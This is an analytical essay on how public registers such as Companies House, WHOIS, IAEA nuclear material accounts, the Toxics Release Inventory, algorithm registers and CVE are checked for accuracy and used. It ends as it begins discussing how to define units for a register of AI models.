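Companies House, Britain's national company registry, charges a private company a penalty of £150 if its accounts are up to a month late, rising to £1,500 after six months, and doubles the penalty for a second late year in a row. Officials don't have to build a case first, because the registry's files show which companies must file, when their accounts were due and when they arrived.

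Small fines of this kind can create a stronger incentive than huge ones that officials seldom impose. The figures below are invented.

| Penalty for a missing entry | Chance of paying | Amount | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large fine after a hearing | 1 in 1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Automatic fine, once | 9 in 10 | $2,000 | $1,800 |
| Automatic fine, monthly for a year | 9 in 10 | $24,000 | $21,600 |

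The real difference may be larger than the table shows. Criminologists generally find that people respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. A manager who has never heard of anyone paying the million-dollar fine may assume there is no chance of having to pay it. An automatic fine also serves as a reminder, and it arrives soon after the violation.

British company accounts are still an imperfect test. Companies House can strike off a company that doesn't respond, which ends its legal existence, and directors who fail to file commit an offence. Lenders and suppliers also read the accounts. Any of these could be a stronger reason to file than a £150 penalty. The FDA has never tried automatic fines, so there is no direct evidence of how trial sponsors would respond to them.

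Small fines won't deter a company with a strong motive to hide something. A drug company that would lose $50 million in sales by publishing a bad result will readily pay $24,000 a year to keep it quiet, and a flat fee may even make silence feel legitimate. An AI developer with billions in revenue could treat such a sum the same way. New York's RAISE Act uses a daily fine, which grows with the delay, but the FDA's record shows that a daily fine achieves little if it never starts accruing. It makes sense to fine lateness automatically and reserve large penalties for false entries and outright refusal, where the sums are large enough to justify a hearing.

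That division works best if software can apply the rule for who must file. It suits a duty that depends on whether a company missed a date. If the duty depends on confidential documents, automatic fines will sometimes be wrong unless registrants have a cheap way to object. Automatic fines also reach only the parties the office knows about, so a data centre operator who registers once could be fined every year after that, while one who has never registered would get no bill. Unless the office has another source of names, such as electricity connections or planning permits, automatic fines could therefore discourage operators from registering in the first place.

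## How filed information is checked

Fines can make a company file on time, but they don't ensure that the filing is accurate. Verification means comparing entries with evidence that the registrants don't control, such as passports, a supplier's invoices or an inspector's measurements. To find out how accurate a registry is, someone has to verify a random sample of its entries.

Many entries can contain errors even when each field is usually right. Suppose a form has ten fields and registrants get each one right 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, only about 60 per cent of entries (0.95^10) have no errors. In practice, careless registrants tend to make several mistakes on one form, so the share of error-free entries is usually higher.

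Registries have five main ways to keep errors out or remove them.

| Method | How it works | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format check at entry | Software tests each field as the registrant fills it in | Blank fields, impossible dates, some unit errors | Any plausible lie |
| Proof of identity | The registrant shows a passport or similar document | Invented people and stolen names | A real person fronting for someone else |
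| Matching | Staff compare the entry with another party's records | Disagreements between the two | A false figure that both parties report |
| Inspection | Someone visits and counts, measures or asks questions | False claims about things an inspector can see | Items outside the sample or hidden before the visit |
| Correction by readers | Anyone who spots an error reports it | Errors that someone recognises and cares about | Confidential fields and entries that nobody reads |

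Most registries check the format of entries because it costs almost nothing per entry, but this doesn't verify that the information is true. For decades, Britain's company register did little beyond format checks.

### Unchecked filing at Companies House

In 2008 Companies House told MPs that it accepted filings in good faith. It received more than eight million documents a year and thought a complete system of checks "nigh on impossible", according to the Business and Enterprise Committee's *Thirteenth Report*. Staff checked, for example, that a director had signed the accounts and that the company's name was correct.

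Nine years later, the registry still had no power to verify directors or office addresses, as James (2017) confirmed in *Companies*, a minister's written answer to Parliament. James argued that errors would come to light anyway because so many people looked at the data.

Kevin Brewer, who set up companies for clients, wanted to show that Companies House did not check the information it received. He registered two companies using the personal details of ministers responsible for the registry, and it accepted both. A court later fined him in what officials thought was Britain's first conviction for false company information, according to Tax Research UK's *Companies House is a national disgrace* (2018).

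Companies House's website carried a small notice that the registry did not verify filings. Many of the 1,400 members surveyed for Which?'s *Getting Companies House in order* did not know this. Companies House received 10,387 applications over disputed company addresses in 2021–22, three times as many as three years earlier. Misused addresses are the kind of error readers are best placed to catch, since people who get a stranger's debt letters have a strong reason to complain.

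### What readers found in the control register

In 2016 Britain began publishing a register of "persons with significant control", which names the people behind each company. It covers anyone with more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes, the right to appoint most of the board, or other significant influence. Anyone can download the whole register. The campaign group Global Witness did so with volunteer data scientists in 2018 and again a year later. The 2019 figures below come from Global Witness's *Revealed* and Tax Research UK's *The UK is still failing to enforce company law* (2019).

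| Companies that | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Declared that nobody controlled them | 335,010 | 336,224 |
| Named a foreign company that probably didn't qualify | 10,150 | 8,872 |
| Named a person who controlled more than 100 companies | over 9,000 | 6,711 |
| Appeared, through a circle of companies, to control themselves | 328 | 487 |

Few of these entries prove that a company lied. A company with five equal shareholders, for example, can truthfully declare that it has no controller, because nobody holds more than 25 per cent. Circular shareholdings are harder to excuse because British law prohibits them, yet their number grew after the campaigners published them. Readers could see the entries were contradictory but could not tell who the real owners were, and the registry had little power to make the companies answer.

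Readers of the UK company register found about 4,000 controllers listed as under two years old, including one who had not been born yet, according to Comsure's *Analysing the UK Register* (2021). Companies House responded by improving its format checks, adding age prompts and fixed menus to the form for new companies.

Readers are also more likely to catch errors in filings about famous people, because few reporters look up companies owned by people who aren't well known. In 2018 newspapers noticed that a property company owned by Jeremy Hunt, then a cabinet minister, had declared no controller, although Hunt and his wife each held more than a quarter of it. Hunt apologised, and his spokesman blamed an accountant's mistake.

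Companies House put non-compliance at about 1.5 per cent of active companies. This figure mainly counted companies that had filed nothing and did not measure how many entries were false.

Britain also uses matching. Banks and other regulated firms must tell Companies House when their information about a client differs from the control register, and Companies House then asks the company to resolve the difference. Vistra's *5th MLD, beneficial owners and Companies House discrepancies reporting* describes the procedure. But matching won't catch a false name if the client gives the same one to both the bank and Companies House. Jofre and Knobel (2025), in *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant Control register*, warn that a falsehood repeated across several companies can pass all the standard checks. They suggest working out what a normal ownership structure looks like and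 investigating the outliers.

### The registrar's new powers

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made the accuracy of the UK companies register one of the registrar's legal objectives, according to Slaughter and May's *Overview of key measures under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act*. Blick Rothenberg's *Enhanced powers of the Registrar of Companies* (2024) explains that since 4 March 2024 the registrar has been able to query, reject, remove or annotate a document that seems inconsistent with other records.

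In the first year of its new powers, Companies House queried or removed information affecting 100,400 companies and rejected more than 10,200 suspicious applications (*Then and now*, 2025). In the year to March 2026 it used its powers on about 158,000 companies, roughly 3 per cent of the register. Its *Third progress report* (2026) adds that staff had by then removed 151,000 office addresses. The company must then correct the entry itself by supplying a proper address, or face removal from the register.

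These counts reflect staff effort, but they don't measure how accurate the entries are. Removals can rise because more entries are false or because staff are looking harder, and staff could distinguish the two only by checking a random sample of entries.

The progress report describes two cases that format checks had let through. In the first, five companies filed false accounts, some forged, that claimed turnovers of up to £642 million. They named reputable accountants as their auditors without the accountants' knowledge, so a single email to each supposed auditor would have exposed the fraud. In the second, investigators looked into three linked firms that had helped register more than 11,000 companies, mostly for clients in China. They found that thousands of these companies had no real presence in Britain, and many shared one address where the post had piled up.

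Such investigations are rare. Companies House referred 231 cases to the Insolvency Service that year, and these led to 19 investigations, or about one for every 290,000 companies.

### Proof of identity since November 2025

Directors and controllers now have to prove who they are, through a government website or an authorised agent such as an accountant. They receive a personal code and link it to each position they hold. Since 18 November 2025 a new company can't register until its directors have done this. Existing directors had to do so by the date of their company's next yearly statement, which fell within the following 12 months.

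| Date in 2026 | Progress |
|---|---|
| 31 March | 3.81 million codes issued, and 3.74 million positions linked to one |
| End of June | 55% of directors and 42% of controllers had reported a verified identity |
| 11 November | 88.1% of companies had met the requirements tied to their yearly statement |
| 18 November | More than 12 million positions verified |

The June figures come from Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026) and the 88.1 per cent from Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026). The June figures count people and the November figure counts companies, so the difference between them misstates progress by an unknown amount. A further 11.4 per cent of companies were "on a route" to compliance or enforcement, a category that includes companies that have not complied.

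The checks have corrected some entries. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports more than 75,000 corrections to personal data and 14,000 inaccurate addresses for controllers. Applications to close a company were 24 per cent higher in the first four and a half months than a year earlier. Some applicants may have had something to hide, but others probably decided that a dormant company wasn't worth the paperwork.

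The registry relied mostly on letters at first. It sent 983,000 to companies that had missed a requirement between November 2025 and May 2026, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026). The Insolvency Service's first prosecutions ended in September with fines for three directors (Young's *Three directors fined in first identity verification prosecutions*).

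Even if identity checks covered everyone, they would not solve the main problem of the control register, because a passport can show that a person exists but not that this person, rather than somebody in the background, controls the company. Companies House lists front directors and complicit agents among the common forms of abuse. By March 2026, agents had carried out about a fifth of the identity checks, and the registry had suspended 74 agents and removed 56. Companies House accepts in its own guidance that impersonation is now much harder "but not impossible" (Companies House, 2025). The duty to verify identity also does not yet cover some groups, including limited partnerships and companies that serve as directors of other companies.

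### How the test changes the result: domain names

Anyone who registers an internet domain name, such as a .com address, must supply a name and contact details, which for years appeared in a public directory called WHOIS. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, commissioned the research institute NORC to find out how many entries were accurate. NORC's *Study of the Accuracy of WHOIS Registrant Contact Information* (2010) is unusual because it went well beyond the registration form.

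The researchers sampled 1,419 records from 16 countries and tested them in three ways. They checked postal records and maps to see whether mail could reach the address. They looked for an independent source, such as a telephone directory, that linked the name to the address. Then they tried to phone the registrants, using numbers found elsewhere, to ask whether they owned the domain and whether the details were right.

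The table compares NORC's results with those of two simpler tests. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, had earlier looked for obviously false entries (*Internet Management*, 2005), and ICANN later tested whether email addresses and phone numbers worked (Domain Mondo, 2016).

| What a record needed to pass | Tester | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| A working email address or phone number | ICANN | 97% |
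| A name and address that were not missing or obviously false | GAO | about 95% |
| An address that mail could reach | NORC | 87% |
| An independent link between name and address | NORC | 50% |
| All three of NORC's tests, allowing for minor faults | NORC | 46% |
| All three of NORC's tests, applied strictly | NORC | 23% |

A registry could therefore report 97 per cent accuracy or 23 per cent, depending on the test. The lowest figure understates accuracy, because people who never answered the phone failed the test even if their entries were honest. About 29 per cent of records had serious faults, such as an address that didn't exist or an owner nobody could trace, and NORC thought deliberate deception was most likely among these. NORC found no stolen identities, as none of the 529 registrants it interviewed denied owning the domain. With a sample of that size, up to about 0.6 per cent of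 similar registrants could still have been victims of identity theft.

Many people registering domains gave vague details because they didn't want their home address on the internet. Others paid a proxy service to be listed in their place. Records naming a proxy service were the most accurate by NORC's tests, but they didn't show who was using the domain.

Because of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, ICANN let the companies that sell domain names hide most personal details from the public. The companies still collect this information, but outsiders with a legitimate reason to see it have to ask. ICANN also suspended its accuracy tests. Registrants now have less reason to lie, since strangers can no longer read their entries, but nobody can repeat NORC's study from the public record to check whether they have become more honest.

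Losing readers who could report errors may have done less harm than it seems. GAO had reported false records, and 33 of them stayed uncorrected. A 2022 EU cybersecurity directive now requires the companies that sell domain names to keep accurate data and have procedures for verifying it.

### How a nuclear plant balances its books

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, has to allow for the possibility that a government will divert nuclear material to a weapon and falsify its reports. Its inspectors rely on a system of accounts in which every figure must agree with others. The operator of each plant records all the uranium and plutonium that arrives or leaves. At intervals it also measures what is in stock and calculates a balance:

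unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The following figures, for a factory that makes uranium fuel, are invented.

| | Uranium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000 |
| Plus receipts | 5,000 |
| Minus shipments | 4,800 |
| Stock according to the books | 1,200 |
| Minus closing stock, as measured | 1,190 |
| Unaccounted for | 10 |

Now suppose a manager has secretly removed another 100 kg, leaving 1,090 kg in the building. An accurate balance would show 110 kg missing. To bring the shortfall back to 10 kg, the manager has to falsify at least one of the four figures, and each has its own check.

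| False figure | What contradicts it |
|---|---|
| Receipts of 4,900 kg | The supplier's report that it shipped 5,000 kg |
| Shipments of 4,900 kg | The customer's report that it received 4,800 kg |
| Opening stock of 900 kg | The previous closing stock of 1,000 kg, which inspectors verified |
| Closing stock of 1,190 kg | Inspectors, who weigh and test the material |

The receiving plant measures each delivery and reports any difference from the supplier's figure. If the supplier declares 100 kg in a drum and the receiver measures 95 kg, both the 5 kg difference and the plant that reported it are on record. The IAEA matches shipments with receipts, including those that cross borders, and tells governments the results twice a year.

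Nuclear inspectors can't open every drum, so they sort similar items into groups and take samples. If 10 drums out of 200 contain sand instead of nuclear material, inspectors who open 20 at random have a 66 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 10. They can also seal a container after measuring its contents and later check only the seal. Cameras record movements between visits. As Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains, seals and cameras work alongside the accounts, which show how much material should be there.

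### Measurement error

A gap of 10 kg can arise without theft, because scales and laboratory tests are imprecise and some powder sticks to the pipes. For a uranium fuel factory, the IAEA expects a typical error (one standard deviation) of 0.3 per cent. For 5,000 kg of receipts, that is 15 kg, so a gap of 10 kg is normal, but one of 110 kg is far outside the normal range.

The threshold for an investigation is a compromise between false alarms and missed thefts. If inspectors investigate every gap above 25 kg, they will investigate an honest factory about one time in 20. But a theft would have to reach about 49 kg for them to catch it 19 times out of 20.

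Plutonium is harder to check, because the expected error at a plant that extracts it from spent fuel is 1 per cent. A large plant that handles 8,000 kg a year would have a typical error of 80 kg, while the IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb. A yearly balance alone could therefore miss enough plutonium for many weapons. More frequent balances help because less material passes through the plant between them. Seals and cameras also help.

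Adding up the gaps over time reveals slow theft. Suppose a thief takes 15 kg from the fuel factory in each of 12 successive periods, and the typical measurement error per period is also 15 kg, so no single loss stands out. The thefts total 180 kg, but independent measurement errors partly cancel, so their typical total is only 15 × √12, or 52 kg. A scale that always reads slightly high is a bigger problem, because its errors add up just as thefts do. Operators therefore have to calibrate their instruments against reference materials.

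However, the IAEA expects records to match the physical count exactly for stores of whole items, such as fuel assemblies. The same should be true of AI chips, which staff can also count.

### Opposed interests and collusion

A report from the second party to a transaction improves a record most when the two parties would gain from opposite lies, as with value added tax. A British builder who charges £1,000 plus £200 in tax could keep the £200 by leaving the job off the books, but a business customer wants the job recorded so that it can reclaim the £200. Hiding the sale would save the builder exactly what it cost the customer, so the two would have no joint gain to split.

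If the customer is a homeowner, who can't reclaim the tax, hiding the job saves £200 that the homeowner and the contractor can split. Cash jobs without a receipt are a familiar result. Collusion is therefore likely whenever a false record makes the two parties better off together. The hidden owner of a company and the person paid to act as its director are in that position. An AI developer and a compute provider in the same corporate group would be too, if they had to report the same training run.

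Suppose the fuel factory's supplier agrees to report shipping 4,900 kg of uranium instead of 5,000 kg. The two reports now match, but the supplier has 100 kg less than its books show. To hide the gap, it has to falsify another figure, perhaps with help from a firm further up the supply chain. The conspiracy has to keep growing until it reaches a point where nobody measures the material, such as an undeclared mine.

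One government may control every plant in the chain, which would make it much easier for the plants to coordinate false reports. The IAEA therefore can't rely on checking domestic reports against each other and has to send its own inspectors.

### Who pays for checking

NORC warned that more accurate domain records would cost more, and that registrants would pay for them through their fees. It also warned that a seller of domain names that demands proof of address will lose customers to one that doesn't, so all sellers have to adopt the stricter rule together.

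Companies House also pays for its new powers through fees. With 5.5 million companies on the register, every extra £10 a year per company raises £55 million. If seven million people each spend 20 minutes proving their identity, and their time is worth £20 an hour, that adds a further cost of about £47 million. The government cites an estimate that a fully verified register would be worth an extra £210 million to £400 million a year, which would easily justify the time spent. But honest directors bear most of the cost, and a check can disrupt the filing it is attached to. Law Debenture's *Companies House and ECCTA* reports that only 55 per cent of yearly statements were arriving on time.

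Letting registrants choose and pay their own checker keeps the cost off the public budget, but a checker who turns clients away loses income. Nuclear inspectors don't have this conflict, because the IAEA's member states fund them. Operators of nuclear facilities pay for their own measurements and record-keeping.

Inspecting everyone on a register is too expensive. If one visit cost £1,000, visiting every British company would cost £5.5 billion. In 2018, Global Witness devised a set of warning signs and found 2,682 companies with at least three of them. Inspectors could visit those companies for about £2.7 million. Fraudsters would learn to avoid the warning signs, so a registry should also inspect some companies at random. Visiting a random sample of 1,000 would cost another £1 million and show how much of the register was true, to within about three percentage points.

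## Public access, confidentiality and use

Inspecting a random sample can show how accurate a register is, but accuracy is worth little if nobody acts on the entries. Here, using a register means making a decision that would have been different without consulting it. For example, a bank uses the International Registry when it searches for earlier claims on an aircraft, finds none, and makes a loan it would otherwise have refused or charged more for. A search that changes no decision does not count as use, such as when a journalist looks up a company, learns nothing and writes the same article.

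Visits to a registry are easy to count, but they don't measure its use. The count includes search engines, students and registrants checking their own entries, and it misses people who get the information from a newspaper or a piece of software. Publication is even weaker evidence of use, because an office can put a file online that nobody opens. To measure use, a researcher has to ask people what they consulted, or compare what they decide with and without the information.

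### From an entry to a changed decision

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) divides disclosure into six steps. A government sets up a scheme, and organisations publish new information under it. Readers work out what the information means for them and act on it. The organisations then notice what readers have done and change their behaviour.

All six steps can happen without the scheme achieving its purpose. Congress introduced American nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer. If a shopper uses them to choose biscuits that are low in calories but high in saturated fat, the labels have changed the shopper's decision, and perhaps the manufacturer's, without improving anyone's heart health. Fung and colleagues would say that the label had an effect but was not effective.

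A register loses people at each step between seeing it and acting on it, and these losses multiply. Suppose one house buyer in ten sees a register of factory emissions, half of those understand it, and one in five of those who understand it can afford to live elsewhere. Then only one buyer in 100 acts on the register, which is too few for any factory manager to notice.

Fung and colleagues reviewed eight American schemes. The successful ones gave information to people who were about to make a decision and had a real choice.

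| Scheme | Main readers | When they can act on it | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows | Diners | Before they walk in | Highly effective |
| Banks' mortgage lending by race, sex, income and area | Campaign groups and bank regulators | When a bank wants approval for a merger | Highly effective |
| Factories' toxic releases | Regulators and, briefly, investors | No fixed moment | Moderately effective |
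| Hospital and surgeon report cards | Few patients | Often too late, or with no choice of hospital | Ineffective |

In Los Angeles, revenue rose at restaurants with good hygiene grades and fell at those with a C, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Mortgage lending disclosure worked because regulators considered the data before approving bank mergers, even though few bank customers would ever read it. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, later extended the analysis to 18 policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

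### The Toxics Release Inventory

The most closely studied of these schemes is the Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, after a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. American factories must report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures for each plant. More than 21,000 facilities reported for 2023, and releases had fallen by 54 per cent in 25 years, according to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*.

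Investors were among the first to react. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) calculated that the companies concerned lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day in June 1989 when the EPA released the first figures. Journalists also wrote more about the heavier polluters. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the firms whose shares fell furthest later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. This is consistent with publication influencing investors, who in turn influenced managers. But these firms may also have had the most waste that was cheap to eliminate, in which case they might have cut more anyway.

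Congress also intended the inventory for people living near the plants, but the evidence that they reacted to it is weaker. In *Regulation and Capitalization of Environmental Amenities*, Bui and Mayer studied house prices in Massachusetts after the first releases. If buyers cared about the figures and believed them, homes near a plant that cleaned up should have gained value. Bui and Mayer found no significant change, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain of more than 0.5 per cent from a large fall in emissions. Emissions also did not fall faster where residents were better able to organise. They point out that a factory loses nothing when nearby homes lose value, and may gain if it wants to buy land. Sanders, however, found that households did revise their beliefs about local pollution when the inventory gave them more data.

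Pressure from the stock market can't explain all of the improvement. When the EPA added chemicals to the list, Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that plants improved faster if they were small, close to their headquarters or owned by private firms, which have no public share price to protect. Managers at these firms may have worried about regulators, or not known how much they were releasing until they had to add it up. Both explanations have support. Federal officials had wanted stricter rules for a decade but lacked the data to argue for them, according to Fung and colleagues, and some manufacturers promised large cuts almost a year before the data were first published.

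*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article, is much more critical of the inventory. It attributes most of the reported decline to "paper changes", such as sending waste to another site, and argues that disclosure works mainly when legal consequences follow from it. It adds that the Environmental Defense Fund and most other groups that once translated the data for the public have stopped. The article's scepticism about the national total is sound, because other rules and changes in industry also affected emissions. But disclosure may still have had an effect, because both the share-price study and the study of the longer list found differences between firms that a national trend can't explain.

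### Whether the reported falls were real

Most of this research relies on figures that the factories supplied. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared these figures with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported falls in emissions did not always come with similar falls in measured pollution. Monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and other factories, so a mismatch at one site is weak evidence of misreporting.

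Their second test used first digits. In many sets of naturally varying numbers, the share that begins with the digit d is close to log₁₀(1 + 1/d), a pattern called Benford's law. About 30 per cent begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. People who guess or invent figures tend to produce a different pattern. The reported releases of lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit Benford's law, which suggests that plants were not giving accurate estimates. The test can't show which plants were wrong or whether they meant to mislead.

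Errors can also make a factory look worse than it is. Boeing reported that its plant in Portland, Oregon, released 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. Some chromium compounds cause cancer, and there were schools downwind. Reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated for months before establishing that the releases had never happened. Boeing had counted the chromium it bought and forgotten that most of it ended up on aircraft or in filters.

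The false figures were on a public website for four years without an outcry. EPA staff did query the plant's data, but the plant told them it was accurate and they apparently did not pursue it. Oregon's regulators were best able to correct the figures, since they had far lower ones with calculations to support them. But they don't normally consult the federal inventory because they have found discrepancies in it before.

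ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 plants that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29 per cent admitted errors. That rate doesn't apply to the whole inventory, because a plant that overstates its emissions is more likely to appear on a list of the worst. Companies also have more reason to correct an overstated figure than an understated one. The corrected map still showed more than 1,000 areas of concern, and residents used it to circulate petitions and apply for air monitors.

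### Registers of government algorithms

Public registers of government algorithms have the more demanding aim of letting citizens question software that affects them. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first city registers on 28 September 2020. The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed them in an editorial, *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, which describes entries that explain what each system does, what data trained it, how officials checked it for bias and whom to contact about it.

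| Register | Date | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki | 2021 | 5 |
| Amsterdam | 2021 | 3 |
| Dutch national register | Launch, December 2022 | Over 100, from 12 public bodies |
| UK central register | January 2025 | 33 |
| One Dutch municipality | 2026 | 18 in use, 2 retired |

The Dutch launch figure comes from Compact's *Beyond transparency*, and the municipality's figure comes from *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), which gives the municipality a fictitious name. The British figure comes from *Use of AI in Government* (2025), in which the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised the slow progress. Britain had made its recording standard mandatory for central departments in 2024. Nobody has a full list of the algorithms that departments use, so the committee could not work out what share of them had been recorded, but 33 is few for the whole of central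 government.

More than half of Dutch municipalities had registered no algorithms, according to research by Nieuwenhuizen reviewed in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026). The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found that only 18 per cent of countries require disclosure of the AI systems that government uses.

In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) objected to what the first registers left out. Amsterdam listed systems for checking parked cars, sorting complaints about public spaces and finding illegal holiday lets, but nothing on welfare or policing, where algorithms had done the most harm. In 2021 the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax office, with the help of automated systems, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. Amsterdam also took two entries off the register's main page that year, including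 one for a camera system that monitored social distancing, and Cath and Jansen could not find out why.

Cath and Jansen called praise for such limited measures "ethics theater", by analogy with security checks that reassure travellers without protecting them. They argued that a list of harmless systems makes government AI look harmless and leaves out the question of whether a city should use it at all. Floridi had argued that officials behave better if they know someone may be watching. Cath and Jansen replied that watching often fails to hold the powerful to account, and that the critics who were already watching did not expect to get enough detail to do their work.

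Later developments address part of this criticism. The municipality with 18 systems has an entry for a tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare. The entry lists the data the tool uses and the legal provisions it applies, and explains how to complain. Wray (2022), in *Cities confront the challenges of algorithm transparency*, reports that Amsterdam has also set up a compulsory register of sensors that covers private companies but not police cameras. But the main gap that Cath and Jansen identified may remain, because a tool that applies published eligibility rules is less contentious than one that scores people for fraud.

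Dutch oversight bodies and campaign groups told Nieuwenhuizen that the register entries were of limited use to them. Only 5 per cent of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and the Dutch form has no separate field for training data. The Dutch standard lets public bodies register a system before they deploy it but doesn't require them to, so residents may first read about a system when it is already running and they have missed the best chance to stop or change it.

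Filling in the form had more effect than reading it, because civil servants had to ask whether a system was justified, which law allowed it and how they would manage its risks. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Algorithm Registers*, therefore concludes that the registers are not yet a meaningful tool for transparency but are "a meaningful box-ticking exercise". This benefit meets the definition of use if an official drops or changes a system as a result. An unpublished internal form could provide it too, although officials may take more care if they expect outsiders to read their answers.

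### CVE, a register that software depends on

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list of software flaws has few casual readers, but computer security depends on it. MITRE, an American non-profit, started it in 1999 because every security product had its own names for the same flaws. Each flaw now gets one number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for a flaw in Log4j, a component of a vast number of programs.

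The CVE list of security flaws shows that a register with very short entries can be heavily used if other systems need its identifiers. A scanner that finds a listed flaw on a company's server reports its CVE number. The company's engineers use the number to look up the supplier's repair, and its insurer or regulator can ask whether they have installed it. None of them needs to visit the CVE website. Leaving a flaw off the list would make it harder for other people's tools to find.

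When people depend on a registry, poor upkeep does more harm. Several hundred organisations, mostly software companies, can issue CVE numbers for flaws within their own remit, so the numbering can grow with demand. A single office at NIST, the US standards agency, adds severity scores and lists of affected products in a separate database, and it fell badly behind in early 2024. In April 2025 the CVE programme itself came within a day of losing its federal funding.

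AI tools for finding flaws then multiplied the workload. More than 100,000 flaws had entered the record by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. In April NIST had already stopped trying to analyse every new entry and started prioritising flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and flaws in software that the federal government uses or in other critical software. Attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, so these priorities are sensible. But a company that relies on NIST's scores now has to assess many of the remaining flaws itself or pay someone else to do so.

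### Trade secrets, security and privacy

The CVE list also shows how a register can handle dangerous information. An organisation can reserve a number for a security flaw and withhold the details until a fix is ready. Earlier publication would help attackers, but users eventually need the details to protect themselves. Delayed publication suits any secret that loses its value with time, including many trade secrets.

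Companies often ask registries to withhold information, not just delay publishing it. The law behind the Toxics Release Inventory lets a firm withhold a chemical's name as a trade secret, but the firm must justify the claim to the EPA and give a general description of the chemical instead. The EU keeps every site's figures in its data centre database confidential, and operators don't have to give a reason. Reviewing each claim takes staff time, but it encourages firms to claim secrecy only where they can justify it.

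A 2018 EU directive required member states to let any member of the public see who owned or controlled a company. An individual and a company challenged Luxembourg's register, and on 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the requirement on privacy grounds in *WM and Sovim SA v Luxembourg Business Registers*.

The court accepted that fighting money laundering can justify some intrusion into private life, but found that public access to the registers was a serious interference that went beyond what was strictly necessary. Anyone with an internet connection could read an owner's name, nationality, country of residence, month and year of birth and stake in the company, then keep the data and pass it on. An earlier directive had limited access to people with a "legitimate interest". The court held that the difficulty of defining that phrase did not justify opening the registers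 to everyone, and added that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering do have such an interest.

Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public almost at once. Directive (EU) 2024/1640 has since set common rules, which countries had to apply by 10 July 2026. Journalists, academics and civil society groups that work on money laundering can qualify for access through their occupation, without showing a connection to a particular company. The register's office normally has 12 working days to answer a first request, and its approval lasts three years. Britain, outside the EU, still publishes its control register in full.

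### Who may see what

Designers who want something between full secrecy and full publication usually either publish an index and keep the details confidential, or limit access to accredited users, and both options have drawbacks.

| Arrangement | What readers can do | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Search, download and compare every entry | Privacy and some trade secrets, and perhaps registrants who fear exposure |
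| Public index, confidential detail | Check whether a firm or product is registered | Outside correction of the hidden fields |
| Access for accredited users | Study the detail, within the office's conditions | Readers whom nobody thought to accredit |

Full publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will spot an error, as the Boeing figures showed. If each of n readers independently has a chance p of noticing a false entry, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A thousand casual readers with a one in 1,000 chance each would find it 63 per cent of the time, and 20 specialists with a one in 20 chance each would find it 64 per cent of the time. Accreditation can therefore preserve much of the checking if the specialists are good and actually look. It works less well for facts that only a neighbour or former employee would know.

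The conditions of access matter as much as who has access. The volunteers who found companies that seemed to own themselves had downloaded the whole British register. An accredited reporter who may only search for one company at a time could not have run the same test. An office that logs searches must also hide the log from registrants, or a suspect could learn of an investigation.

A registry's public index can be short. McKernon and colleagues want their proposed AI registry to be "pragmatically confidential and secure", but they also want businesses to check that a model is registered before using it, which would be impossible if the list were secret. The public part would need at least the model's name or number, the responsible developer and whether the entry is current. Developers could file the rest in confidence.

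The index fails if it omits the most sensitive entries. Under the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a non-public section of the database, as Peljto and colleagues note. Police have good reasons to hide how some of these systems work, since suspects could learn to evade them. But hiding the details would often be enough, and publishing the agency's name and the general type of system would still let a court, a journalist or a member of parliament ask about it. Britain's standard partly does this by dividing each entry into a short summary of what a tool does and a second tier with its technical specifications, data and risks.

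## Registers of AI models and their developers

Officials who keep a register of AI models need a rule for what counts as a separate model. An aircraft keeps its serial number for life, but a developer may change a model every few weeks, sell it under several names and let customers alter it.

Suppose a developer trains one large model and releases it as a chatbot. Over the next year it updates the model four times and fine-tunes one copy for programming and another for medicine. It also distils the model, which means training a much smaller one to imitate its answers, to get a version that can run on a phone. There are now eight versions. The developer sells two products that use them, and 30 other firms each build one.

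| Unit of registration | Entries | Registrants | What the entries are good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 1 | Knowing whom to call |
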